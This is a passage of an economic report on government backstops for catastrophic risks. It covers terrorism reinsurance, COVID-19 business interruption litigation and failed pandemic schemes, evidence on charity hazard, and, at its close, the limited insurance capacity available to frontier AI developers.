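These schemes show that a public insurer can price relative risk without knowing how often disasters happen. It decides how much money to collect, perhaps by choosing a target for its fund, and then divides the bill according to each customer's share of the risk. If terrorism is 20 times rarer than assumed, everyone has paid too much, but the owner of a city-centre tower six times as risky as a rural warehouse should still pay six times the rate.

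The ranking has to be right, however. Risk Rating 2.0 can compare millions of buildings and decades of floods, but Pool Re has far fewer attacks to learn from, and terrorists can respond to security by choosing another target. Golders Green was outside the central London districts that paid Pool Re's highest rate. The ranking is probably weakest for the disasters that would reach the Treasury, such as a chemical or cyber attack, because a building's exposure to them may depend little on its postcode. Anyone setting a fee for AI developers would have to rank a handful of companies with even less experience to go on.

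A correct ranking also does not show how much a precaution is worth. Suppose a company could halve its chance of causing the $50 billion loss by spending $50 million a year. If that chance were 1 in 100 a year, the precaution would avoid $250 million of expected losses annually, well worth the cost. If it were 1 in 2,000, the precaution would avoid only $12.5 million. The company's relative risk falls by half in both cases, but its discount depends on the total the insurer has decided to collect. If that total is too low, the company will be better off without the precaution, even if premiums are ranked perfectly.

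A scheme that prices only relative risk can share costs fairly and discourage insurers from concentrating their cover on obvious targets, but it cannot determine how safe an industry should be. A government has to decide that by setting a charge or a safety standard based on its judgment of how likely and how severe the worst losses are, and then defend its decision through long periods without a catastrophe.

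## COVID-19: business interruption losses and the reinsurance schemes that were not adopted

When governments closed restaurants, shops and offices in March 2020 to slow COVID-19, many owners claimed on their business interruption insurance. Most American claims failed because the policies required physical damage or excluded viruses. In Britain some policies covered disease, and insurers paid about £1.7 billion after the financial regulator won a test case. Insurers, brokers and members of Congress proposed that the state reinsure losses from the next pandemic, much as it already did for terrorism. None of the main American, British or French plans became law, and governments relied on emergency aid instead.

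### Physical damage and the virus exclusion

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a business loses while it cannot operate. It is usually part of a property policy and pays only if "direct physical loss or damage" caused the stoppage. If a fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the insurer pays for the repairs and for the income lost until the restaurant reopens.

Many policies also cover closures by a "civil authority", but on narrow terms. *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group, explains that this cover usually applies only if officials closed the area because of damage to another property within a mile. It typically begins after 72 hours and ends three or four weeks later. A statewide stay-at-home order does not meet these terms unless a court treats the whole state as damaged property.

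After paying claims from the 2003 SARS outbreak, insurers also wanted clearer policy wording on epidemics. In 2006 ISO, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published an exclusion for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that can make people ill. *ISO Excluded Coronavirus Coverage 15 Years Ago*, by the law firm White and Williams, notes that the exclusion expressly applies to business income and that ISO's circular to state regulators named SARS and avian flu. By 2020 more than 80 percent of business interruption policies excluded viruses or contamination, according to Campbell (2025) in *Companion Case Briefs*.

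Businesses whose policies lacked the exclusion argued that their insurers had chosen to leave it out. California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other policyholders made this argument in a brief to California's Supreme Court. An insurer could answer that it needed no exclusion for a loss the policy had never covered, so the argument depended on whether a restaurant forced to close its dining room had suffered a "physical loss".

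### How American courts ruled

Most American courts decided that COVID-19 business interruption claims did not involve the physical loss or damage required for coverage. The first federal appeals court to consider the question held in 2021 that property must be physically altered, contaminated or destroyed, and nearly every other federal appeals court agreed. By mid-December 2021 businesses had filed about 2,122 COVID-19 coverage cases. Insurers had won more than 95 percent of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss and more than 76 percent of 176 state rulings, according to University of Pennsylvania figures in JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*.

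State supreme courts have the final word on most insurance contracts, and at least 20 have ruled for insurers, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm that represented an insurer. Pennsylvania's court rejected a dental practice's claim in 2024. The court noted that the policy paid only for a "period of restoration", which ended when the owner had repaired, rebuilt or replaced the property, so a practice with nothing to repair had no such period.

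North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed in December 2024, ruling for 16 restaurants and bars that had sued Cincinnati Insurance. Their policies covered physical "loss" or physical "damage", and the court reasoned that the two words must mean different things. A reasonable owner could take "loss" to include losing the use of a dining room. The insurer's reading was also reasonable, but courts resolve such ambiguity against the insurer because it wrote the contract. The policies had no virus exclusion that might have barred the claims.

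On the same day, the court ruled against Cato, a clothing chain with more than 1,300 stores. It accepted that Cato had suffered a physical loss, but Cato's policy with Zurich excluded contamination, which the policy defined to include viruses. Vermont is the only other state whose high court has ruled for policyholders, according to *North Carolina Supreme Court Finds Coverage for Restaurants' COVID-19 Business Income Losses* (2024), by Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders.

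The North Carolina ruling probably came too late to help many other businesses. *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025), by Robinson Cole, which advises insurers, points out that property policies there generally give the owner two or three years to sue, and that those periods had expired.

Insurers had paid little by the end of the first year. In November 2020 American insurance regulators counted 210,454 claims related to the pandemic. Insurers had closed 84 percent of them without payment and 2 percent with payment, and had paid $420 million in total. This figure excludes some of insurers' pandemic losses, such as those from cancelled events. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported estimates of total insured losses in the tens of billions of dollars, probably more than those from the September 11 attacks.

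Legislators in eleven states and Puerto Rico introduced bills that would have made insurers pay some or all COVID-19 losses regardless of their contracts. The US Constitution limits states' power to rewrite existing private contracts, and none of the bills had passed by June 2021. A group of trade associations unsuccessfully asked Congress to create a fund loosely modelled on the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund.

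### The British test case

Some British policies included extensions that did not require physical damage. A typical disease clause covered interruption after a case of a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) within 25 miles of the premises. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, took a sample of policy wordings to court in 2020 so that thousands of small businesses would not each have to sue.

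Where a policy covered disease within 25 miles of a pub, insurers argued that a few local cases had not caused the pub's losses, because the government would have closed every pub in the country without them. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021. It held that the government had acted because of all the cases in the country taken together, and that each was an equally effective cause of the lockdown, so one case within 25 miles was enough. Under the insurers' reasoning, the policy would have paid for a small local outbreak but not for an epidemic that had spread beyond the 25-mile limit.

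The court also limited how far insurers could reduce a claim. They could not argue that fear of the virus would have kept customers away even if the pub had stayed open, because that fear had the same underlying cause as the closure.

By March 2023, insurers had paid £1.41 billion to settle 36,904 claims, or about £38,000 each, according to the final count in the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). They had paid another £295 million towards 1,074 unsettled claims, an average of £275,000 each. About 5,000 of the 43,027 policyholders with accepted claims had received nothing two years after the ruling. The figures leave out contracts for large risks, so the total cost to insurers was higher.

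British insurers paid these claims without a rescue, but only a minority of policies had the relevant clauses, so this is weak evidence that insurers could have covered the whole economy.

### A month of losses against the industry's capital

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for insurers, estimated early in the pandemic that closures were costing small businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. American home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion of surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe. Only 30 to 40 percent of small businesses had business interruption insurance. The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that businesses with this insurance lost as much on average as those without it.

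| Who is covered | Cost per month | How long the surplus would last |
|---|---|---|
| Every small business | $255bn to $431bn | 1.9 to 3.1 months |
| Only those with business interruption policies | $77bn to $172bn | 4.6 to 10.5 months |

Insurers need the same surplus to pay for hurricanes and car crashes. They collected only about $6 billion a month in commercial property premiums, so even on the lower estimate, one month of insured closures would have cost more than a year of those premiums.

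APCIA used these numbers, which probably reflect losses in the worst weeks, to argue that its members should not have to pay. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation noted that losses likely fell as states relaxed their orders and businesses adapted. But even if losses were a quarter of the lower estimate, covering every small business would have used up the surplus in about a year. Limited capacity was therefore an obstacle to full private cover, though it would not have prevented insurers from bearing a small part of the loss.

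Businesses failed to buy pandemic cover even when insurers had the capacity to offer it. In 2018 the broker Marsh launched PathogenRX, developed with the reinsurer Munich Re and Metabiota, a company that modelled epidemics. Marsh aimed it at airlines, hotels, casinos, retailers and other businesses that depend on people gathering or travelling. The policy was parametric, meaning it would pay when a measured event occurred instead of after an adjuster had examined the loss. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reported that no company had bought it. Managers may have thought the price too high, the danger too remote or their existing policies sufficient.

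### The rival American plans

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on the terrorism programme. Private insurers would sell the cover and the Treasury would pay most of their losses. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawmaker Details Federal Reinsurance for Pandemic Business Interruption, Event Losses* (2020), the programme would begin paying once the industry's insured losses passed $250 million. Each insurer would have a deductible equal to 5 percent of its previous year's premiums, and the Treasury would pay 95 percent of its losses above that. Payments would stop when total losses reached $750 billion in a year.

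Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of relevant premium faced $10 billion of pandemic claims. Under the pandemic bill, it would pay its $100 million deductible and 5 percent of the remaining $9.9 billion, or $595 million in total. Under the terrorism programme, it would pay $2.32 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* points out that the pandemic bill was also more generous because it had no recoupment surcharge. But insurers could decide each year whether to take part, whereas the terrorism law requires them to offer cover.

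Five days before Maloney introduced her bill, APCIA and two other trade groups had proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program, under which insurers would have carried none of the risk. A business would buy protection from the federal government through an ordinary insurance agent, covering up to 80 percent of its payroll, benefits and running costs for three months. It would have to pay at least 90 days before the president declared a viral emergency, a rule meant to stop businesses from buying once an outbreak was in the news, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers, Agents Propose Pandemic Business Relief Plan; Plaintiffs Offer BIG Compromise* (2020). Payments would follow the declaration automatically.

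If every small business had joined, three months of payments would have cost between $612 billion and $1.03 trillion, based on APCIA's estimates. The trade groups later added optional extra cover for larger companies, for which insurers would take 10 percent of the risk and the government 90 percent.

The insurer Chubb broke with the trade groups in July. Chubb's *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020) has one part for businesses with up to 500 employees and another, called Pandemic Re, for larger ones. Insurers would have to offer the smaller businesses cover that pays three months of payroll after a 14-day wait. The industry would pay 6 percent of the first $250 billion, or $15 billion, rising to $30 billion over twenty years. The government would pay the rest of the first $250 billion and all of the next $500 billion.

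| | Maloney's bill | Trade groups' programme | Chubb, small firms | Chubb, larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers must take part | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payment to a business | Loss its policy covers | Up to 80% of costs for three months | Three months' payroll | Up to three months' costs, at most $50m |
| Limit on total payments | $750bn | None | $750bn | $400bn |
| Insurers' largest share at first | About $47bn | None in the basic programme | $15bn | $15bn |
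| Charge for the state's share | None | Rate set by the Treasury | None | Price based on risk |

Under the plan for small firms, a restaurant with a monthly payroll of $100,000 would receive $300,000 in a pandemic. If such a pandemic came once every 50 years, the payout would average $6,000 a year. But in the first layer, the insurer would pay only $18,000 of the $300,000, and taxpayers would pay the rest without charging the restaurant for it. The restaurant's premium would therefore be only $360 a year, before expenses and profit.

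The insurer Zurich suggested charging more. Its draft, which appears in the U.S. Treasury's *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms* (2020), would charge businesses with fewer than 500 employees 2 percent of the amount covered and larger ones 3 percent. A business with a qualifying plan for reducing its risk would pay half a percentage point less. The restaurant would pay $6,000 a year, or $4,500 with the discount, and the government would still subsidize the premium.

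That discount might encourage preparation, but it would not have reduced the insurer's expected claims by much. A restaurant can't prevent a pandemic by improving its ventilation, and it would receive the same fixed payment whether or not it had prepared. Fixed payments do help limit moral hazard, however. If the restaurant earned $50,000 from takeaway meals while its dining room was closed, it would keep that money as well as the full $300,000. An ordinary policy would deduct the takeaway income from the payment, leaving the owner less reason to earn it.

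The Business Continuity Coalition (2020), which represented companies that buy insurance, wanted to require property insurers to offer pandemic cover, with a federal corporation reinsuring most of it. Its members would have gained the most certainty from this plan.

### Pandemic Re in Britain and the plans in Europe

In Britain, a group of insurance executives led by Stephen Catlin, a veteran of the Lloyd's of London market, proposed a scheme called Pandemic Re in 2020, modelled on Pool Re. Its fund would have started with little money, so the Treasury would have had to pay almost all the claims from a pandemic in the scheme's early years. The government did not adopt it.

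In June 2020, the French insurers' federation proposed a scheme called CATEX, which would have paid small and medium-sized businesses a fixed sum if the authorities closed them during a pandemic or another exceptional catastrophe. Payments could have reached €20 billion a year. Insurers would have paid up to €2 billion of this, and the state would have paid the rest through its public reinsurer, CCR. Insurers would have added the cover to fire policies, which nearly all businesses hold, so that enough businesses would have it. Business groups resisted a new compulsory charge during a recession, and by the end of 2020 the finance ministry had abandoned the idea in favour of letting companies set aside their own reserves.

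The European insurance regulator, EIOPA, published a paper on shared solutions in July 2020 and another on the insurability of business interruption in February 2021. It concluded that private insurers could not cover pandemic losses alone, and examined combinations of prevention, standard products and public reinsurance, including a possible European layer above the national ones. Countries hit by the same pandemic at the same time cannot spread much of the loss among themselves, so the main benefit of a European layer would have been access to shared borrowing.

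### Why the plans failed

Insurers objected mainly that pandemic losses occur everywhere at once. APCIA's head, David Sampson, called any such risk "by definition, uninsurable" in *Insurers Group To Promote Pandemic Backstop Alternative to Congress*.

Chubb (2020) agreed that neither insurers nor investors could pay for a shutdown of the American economy, but that does not rule out their paying for part of it. Under Chubb's two proposed programmes, insurers would have risked $30 billion in the first year, less than 4 percent of their surplus. Their inability to cover the whole loss is therefore a good reason for a large public share, but a poor reason to exclude private insurers entirely.

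Another difficulty is that governments order many of the closures that cause the losses. An insurer can study how often restaurants catch fire, but for a pandemic it also has to predict how long governors will keep them shut. Governors might keep businesses closed longer if the federal government were paying. The trade groups' plan offered some protection against this by requiring the president to approve a governor's request for the declaration.

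The same fact is also an argument for public cover, because taxpayers have a reason to share the cost when the state closes a business to protect other people's health. Owners who know they will be compensated may also accept an early closure more readily, and closing earlier might shorten the outbreak.

It would also be hard to separate losses caused by closures from those caused by the recession. A hotel may lose guests because of an order, because people fear infection or because companies have cut travel budgets. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warned that insurers might cover ordinary recession losses. Paying a multiple of payroll avoids measuring the cause, but it gives an empty hotel the same sum as an accounting firm with equal payroll whose staff can work from home, if the order restricts both. The trade groups planned to limit this by paying only the types of business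 named in the closure orders.

Insurers also disagreed about how much of the risk to keep. Under the two parts of Chubb's plan combined, the industry would have borne $30 billion of a possible $1.15 trillion in the first year, or 2.6 percent. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thought that with such a small industry share, the arrangement might add little to a government programme. Chubb (2020) had already argued that bearing some of the risk would give insurers a reason to study pandemics and advise their customers. The plan would also have had the advantage of using insurers' existing offices and payment systems, but a government could hire insurers to process payments without asking them to bear any risk.

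Maloney's bill would have left insurers with more of the losses, and the main trade groups opposed it. Its limits applied to each calendar year, so an insurer could owe a new deductible if a pandemic lasted into January. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also argued that if few insurers joined, each would have to carry a larger share of the risk. This seems overstated, because an insurer would pay only for policies it had sold. A better reason to expect few insurers to join is that participants would have to offer pandemic cover on the same terms as their other business interruption cover, and then examine perhaps millions of claims at once.

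Demand might also have been low. Bars and hotels would face high premiums if prices followed risk, while businesses that expected to stay open would see little reason to buy cover. Chubb itself expected only about 30 percent of larger companies to buy, but 90 percent of small businesses, because small businesses that refused would have to sign away their right to federal pandemic aid. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubted that a government would enforce that waiver during a crisis. Enforcing it would have meant letting a restaurant close for good, and its staff lose their jobs, because the owner had declined a policy several years earlier.

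By the time Congress discussed these plans, businesses were already receiving federal aid for which they had paid no premium. In March 2020 Congress had created the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered businesses with up to 500 employees loans that they did not have to repay if they spent the money on wages and certain other costs. The programme had disbursed $762 billion by April 18, 2021, which is within the $612 billion to $1.03 trillion range for the trade groups' plan at full participation.

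Chubb argued that aid designed in a crisis was slow, wasteful and unfair, and that a plan agreed beforehand would tell businesses what to expect. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation accepted that in theory but noted how quickly Congress had acted. It recommended a small automatic scheme to support businesses for the first weeks of a pandemic, followed by aid designed for that disease. This was a reasonable compromise, since nobody can know whether the next pandemic will close businesses for six weeks or two years. But each later package would still depend on Congress, and taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost.

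Emergency aid was probably the main reason pressure for a permanent scheme faded. The proposed plans covered only future pandemics, so they offered nothing to a restaurant failing in 2020. Lenders had often required terrorism insurance, which gave them and developers a reason to press for the 2002 law, but they had not generally required pandemic cover, so businesses could still borrow without it. The insurance industry was also split. Chubb, Marsh and Farmers supported shared cover, while the largest trade groups wanted the government to take on all of the basic risk.

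### Narrow schemes that did start

British ministers rejected a general pandemic reinsurer but agreed to cover particular activities that could not restart without insurance.

| British scheme | Public commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trade credit reinsurance | Up to £10bn | April 2020 to June 2021 |
| Film and television production | Up to £500m | October 2020 to April 2022 (new productions) |
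| Live events reinsurance | More than £750m | September 2021 to September 2022 |

These amounts were limits on what the Treasury might have to pay, not what it spent.

Trade credit insurance pays a supplier when a customer fails to pay its bills. As the economy closed, insurers expected many more unpaid bills and could have withdrawn their cover. A clothing maker might then have demanded cash before delivering to a shop, and a shop without the cash might have failed. The government reinsured existing insurers in return for premiums so that they would maintain the cover. This scheme came closest to ordinary public reinsurance, with private companies still choosing customers and handling claims.

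Investors and banks usually finance a film only if insurance covers the cost of stopping it, and insurers had begun to exclude COVID-19. So the state offered to pay part of the cost if illness or restrictions delayed or ended filming. Producers paid a fee for this cover. They also bore the first part of any loss, which gave them a reason to test crew members and keep them apart.

Insurers at Lloyd's sold policies for live events, with the government as reinsurer. Organizers paid 5 percent of the value they insured, so premiums from 20 events of equal value would cover one full payout, before expenses. The policy paid if new government restrictions made an event illegal, but not if social distancing made it unprofitable or the main performer caught the virus. Many organizers found this coverage too narrow. Sales began only in September 2021, after most of that summer's festivals.

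Each scheme covered an activity that clearly depended on insurance, and each had a spending limit and an end date. Ministers also knew by then which disease they were insuring against and could control the restrictions that might lead to claims. A permanent pandemic reinsurer would have had at most one of these advantages, the spending limit. The live-events scheme shows that public money doesn't guarantee a useful product, even for a narrow risk.

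The British schemes ended as planned, and no general pandemic scheme appears to have returned in 2025 or 2026. Maloney's bill expired when the 116th Congress ended in January 2021. The Senate's 2026 bill to renew the terrorism programme, as introduced, did not add pandemics.

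## The cases compared: who paid, and whether anyone took more care

The public paid for much of the loss after September 11 and during the pandemic, and the Japanese state has advanced nearly all the compensation for Fukushima. The American nuclear pool, the American terrorism programme and the British Treasury's guarantee to Pool Re have never had to pay. In the table below, the last payer is whoever bears what remains of a very large loss after the other layers run out.

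| Case | First payer | Last payer | Paid before or after the loss | Does price follow risk? | Who inspects | Has the backstop paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear accidents | The plant's insurers | Nobody assigned | Insurance before, pool after | Not in the pool | Insurers, INPO, NRC | No, only the insurers have |
| Fukushima | The state, under an insurance contract | Nuclear companies, their customers and taxpayers | Almost all after | No | Government regulator | Yes, ¥11.5tn by March 2026 |
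| September 11 airlines | Airlines' insurers | Taxpayers and owners of damaged property | After | No | Federal government, since late 2001 | Yes, almost $24bn awarded |
| US terrorism programme | Insurers | Policyholders and taxpayers, but nobody above $100bn | After | No | Insurers, if they choose | No |
| Pool Re | Insurers | The Treasury, partly as a lender | Before | Partly | Pool Re and insurers | No, only Pool Re's own fund has |
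| COVID-19 in the US | Businesses | Taxpayers | After | No | Nobody | Yes, $762bn by April 2021 |

Pool Re is the only one of these schemes that charges for its main cover in advance and adjusts the price to the risk, but its customers can do little to prevent a terrorist attack. Reactor owners can prevent accidents, but what they owe the nuclear pool does not depend on how well they run their plants. The rule for American space launches comes closer to making those who control a risk pay according to its size, because a company with a more dangerous rocket has to buy more insurance.

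### Bearing a loss and preventing it

The party that bears a loss often could not have prevented it. How a nuclear operator trains staff and maintains equipment affects both the chance of an accident and the damage it would do. Airlines had similar influence over hijackings while they were responsible for screening passengers. The owner of an office tower can limit the damage with barriers or choose a less prominent site, but has almost no influence over whether terrorists attack the city. A shopkeeper can't reduce the chance of a pandemic or stop the government from closing shops.

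A premium can make a disaster less likely only if the person paying it has some control over the cause. If a better cooling system would cut a nuclear operator's premium from $10 million a year to $5 million, the operator has good reason to install it. A shopkeeper's pandemic premium might reflect the risk just as accurately, but the shopkeeper could lower it only by changing trades. Charging the shopkeeper may still be fair, since taxpayers would otherwise pay, but is unlikely to prevent anything. Free cover therefore does the most harm in industries that cause their own accidents.

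More private protection against terrorism is not always better for society. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, modelled terrorists who divide a fixed budget among several targets. If one owner installs visible barriers, the terrorists gain less per dollar from attacking that building, so they shift some of their money to attacking the others. Owners don't account for this added risk to their neighbours, so they may spend too much on protection. Subsidizing insurance can help by making protection less attractive.

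This result is theoretical and assumes that terrorists can see the protection and that their budget does not shrink when attacks become harder. Lakdawalla and Zanjani contrast it with hidden tracking devices in cars, which deter theft of all cars because thieves cannot tell which ones have them. Nuclear accidents are different because making one reactor safer does not make an accident at another plant more likely.

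The timing of payment also affects care. According to research Trout cites, organizations neglect rare accidents because managers hold their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. If the chance of an accident that makes every reactor owner pay into the pool is 1 in 500 each year, a manager who stays for four years has less than a 1 percent chance of facing that bill, whereas an advance premium would appear in every year's accounts. Trout also cites studies finding that companies with low profit margins have more workplace injuries or less safe products. The link may not be causal, but a large bill after one company's accident might leave the others with less to spend on safety.

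An advance fee gives a company no reason to take more care unless the fee depends on what the company does. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes how the American government, when it still indemnified large reactors, charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

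### If the state would pay anyway

The main defence of a formal backstop is that the state will end up paying with or without one. The economist James Buchanan described the underlying problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". As ProMarket summarizes it, a Samaritan gives a man money in the hope that he will work, but he takes the money and does not work. If she refused, he would eventually find work, but she would first have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to accept that short-term pain.

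Suppose that after a disaster, rescuing the companies involved would cost the government $17 billion, while letting them fail would do $40 billion of damage to the economy. The rescue is cheaper, whatever ministers said beforehand. Companies and their lenders can work this out in advance, so a threat to let them fail has little effect on how they behave.

There is good evidence that Americans came to expect more help. *When All Else Fails* (Moss 2002) treats managing risk as one of government's main functions, including limited liability and deposit insurance as well as disaster relief. In an earlier study, Moss calculated that federal aid equalled 6.2 percent of the damage from Hurricane Diane in 1955, 48.3 percent from Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972 and 52.5 percent from the Midwest floods of 1993. He chose these disasters partly because private insurance covered little of the damage, so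 they are not a random sample. The figure for Hurricane Sandy in 2012 was 75 percent, according to *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky 2013). Most such aid, however, goes to local governments for rebuilding.

Government rescue is not certain, however. Lakdawalla and Zanjani point out that campaigns for federal intervention failed during the liability insurance crisis of the late 1980s and after Hurricane Andrew disrupted the reinsurance market in the early 1990s. The table also overstates how readily governments help, because it includes only cases in which a government stepped in or seriously considered it.

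If a government rescue is likely, a law that makes the industry pay first can leave taxpayers with less of the loss than having no law at all. Suppose a company worth $3 billion causes a $20 billion accident.

| Law in force | Industry pays | Taxpayers or victims bear |
|---|---|---|
| No special law | $3bn | $17bn |
| Industry pays the first $10bn, the state guarantees the rest | $10bn | $10bn |
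| Cap of $1bn on the company's liability, with no pool | $1bn | $19bn |

The improvement in the second row comes entirely from the industry's $10 billion. The state's guarantee determines whether taxpayers or victims bear the rest of the loss, but does not reduce it. The argument is therefore stronger for the American nuclear pool than for the 2001 cap on airline liability, which limited what two companies owed without requiring the rest of the industry to contribute.

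The calculation assumes that the law does not change how many accidents happen. But a written guarantee can make an industry larger, because investors will fund projects they would otherwise consider too dangerous. If accidents became 70 percent more frequent in the example, the public would bear as much on average as it did without the law. In the 1950s, reactor builders warned that they would stay out of nuclear power without a liability limit. If they meant it, the alternative to the Price-Anderson Act was a smaller nuclear industry, or none, rather than a free rescue after an accident. The extra reactors may still have been worth having, but the companies' willingness to build them does not prove it, since they would not have borne the full cost of an accident.

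A guarantee also removes lenders' doubt about whether a rescue will come. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to a company, thinks a rescue after an accident is 70 percent likely, and would recover nothing without one. Its expected loss if an accident happens is $300 million, which gives it some reason to ask about safety. If the law guarantees a rescue, that expected loss falls to zero. A law that compensates victims but lets shareholders and lenders lose their money would avoid this problem. Japan's rescue of TEPCO, by contrast, protected lenders as well as victims.

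Trout argues that the American nuclear and terrorism schemes probably reduced charity hazard, because private insurance became more common and companies accepted more financial responsibility in return for a clear government promise. But the law required reactor owners to buy insurance and insurers to offer terrorism cover. The increase in private insurance is therefore better evidence of what a government can demand in exchange for a guarantee than of what a guarantee achieves by itself.

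American flood insurance shows that a government can set up a formal scheme and still end up paying informally. Congress created the programme in 1968 to escape the Samaritan's dilemma, according to the Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program*. Yet when the Midwest flooded in 1993, only about 11 percent of the victims had flood insurance. Moss reports that the programme paid them $297 million, while the federal government spent $6.3 billion on the disaster.

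### Flood aid and the demand for insurance

Most empirical research on charity hazard concerns American households and flood insurance. Simply comparing places that received aid with places that did not would be misleading, because people with insurance need less aid. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in aid that are unrelated to the demand for insurance. In their 2013 paper, Kousky and colleagues used the extra disaster aid that American counties tend to receive in election years when they matter more to the outcome. There is no obvious reason why a county's electoral importance should affect flood insurance except through aid.

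*Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) covers household flood insurance purchases across the United States from 2000 to 2011. Federal grants to households reduced the average amount of cover bought in the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That is more than the average flood grant of $2,984, but only about 3 percent of average cover. A typical household's cover would have fallen from roughly $150,000 to $145,000, which matters only if a flood does more than $145,000 of damage. Low-interest government loans had no systematic effect.

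The grants to households did not change how many had insurance, probably because the government requires many recipients to buy a policy. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that the number of policies in a county rose by 5.2 percent in the year after a federal payout, which the same requirement could explain. But Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that fewer households bought insurance after federal grants for cleaning up and rebuilding public infrastructure. Households do not receive those grants, so the grants do not require anyone to buy insurance.

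The average may also combine opposite reactions. In the 2013 paper, which used only Florida data, cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest average grants but rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggested that people who receive small grants learn not to rely on aid. If so, governments could give modest help after a disaster without weakening the demand for insurance.

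These studies measure what people do after receiving aid, but charity hazard comes from expecting aid beforehand. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) used a 2010 survey of property owners near the Gulf Coast, excluding anyone who might already have received aid, which left 548 households. Those who expected to qualify for a home-repair grant were 25 to 42 percent less likely to have flood insurance. Extrapolating to the whole country, the paper estimates that charity hazard could account for 817,000 uninsured homes and $526 million a year in lost premiums.

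This effect is much larger than the 3 percent reduction in cover, but it is less certain. An earlier analysis of data from the same survey found that people who expected aid were more likely to be insured. The result reversed only after Landry and colleagues used the local history of aid and the area's political representation to isolate the effect of expectations. They also counted a household as expecting aid if it rated its chances at 3 out of 5, so the group includes people who were unsure.

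### Evidence on precautions

The evidence that expecting aid makes people take less care is more mixed than the evidence that it makes them buy less insurance. Landry and colleagues describe a study of flood-prone parts of New York City in which homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to have raised their houses. In Germany, another researcher found that homeowners who expected aid took more precautions, while some tenants took fewer. The broadest evidence comes from Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt's study of 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. It found that past foreign aid had weakened countries' incentives to protect themselves, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*.

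We can't learn much about large companies from this research. A family deciding whether to raise its house may know little about its flood risk or the rules for aid, but a power company employs engineers and lawyers to study such questions. The company might therefore respond more strongly to an expected rescue, though a regulator also checks its precautions.

In *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) compared American insurers' terrorism cover, which the government reinsures free of charge, with their property cover, which it does not. They found that the insurers had spread their terrorism business much less widely, and called this "tentative evidence for moral hazard". They were right to be cautious, because demand for terrorism cover may be concentrated in a few large cities, so an insurer could end up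 with less varied business even if it paid full price for reinsurance.

Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2015) found that companies' demand for terrorism insurance responds little to price, and less than their demand for property insurance does. If the Treasury charged insurers for reinsurance and they passed on the cost, most of these companies would probably keep their cover. This weakens the case for providing the reinsurance free, at least for large firms. But the study did not measure whether insured companies spent less on guards, barriers or evacuation plans, so it leaves the effect of terrorism cover on security uncertain.

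The evidence on nuclear liability caps and safety is weaker still. Price-Anderson applies the same limit to every large American reactor, so capped plants can't be compared with uncapped ones in the same country. Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988, but the change covered the whole industry at once, while INPO and the NRC were also pushing plants to improve, so its effect on safety is hard to isolate. A comparison with Japan, where liability is unlimited, would make unlimited liability look more dangerous, but the result would depend on one event, the tsunami that struck Fukushima.

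The claims record and the subsidy estimates therefore do not show whether the cap made operators less careful, and major accidents are too rare to settle the question. A better test would compare trends in minor safety failures, such as emergency shutdowns, between countries that changed their liability limits and countries that did not. That comparison could still mislead, because a government that raises the limit after an accident is likely to tighten its safety rules at the same time.

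## Proposed backstops for frontier AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed public documents for its share offering on October 26, 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review quotes another passage, in which Anthropic says it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

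The policies on sale support this warning, even though companies that go public usually list many risks. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. OpenAI has reportedly obtained only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and has considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors alone cost $1.5 billion, and the company paid some of it from its own funds, Semafor reports.

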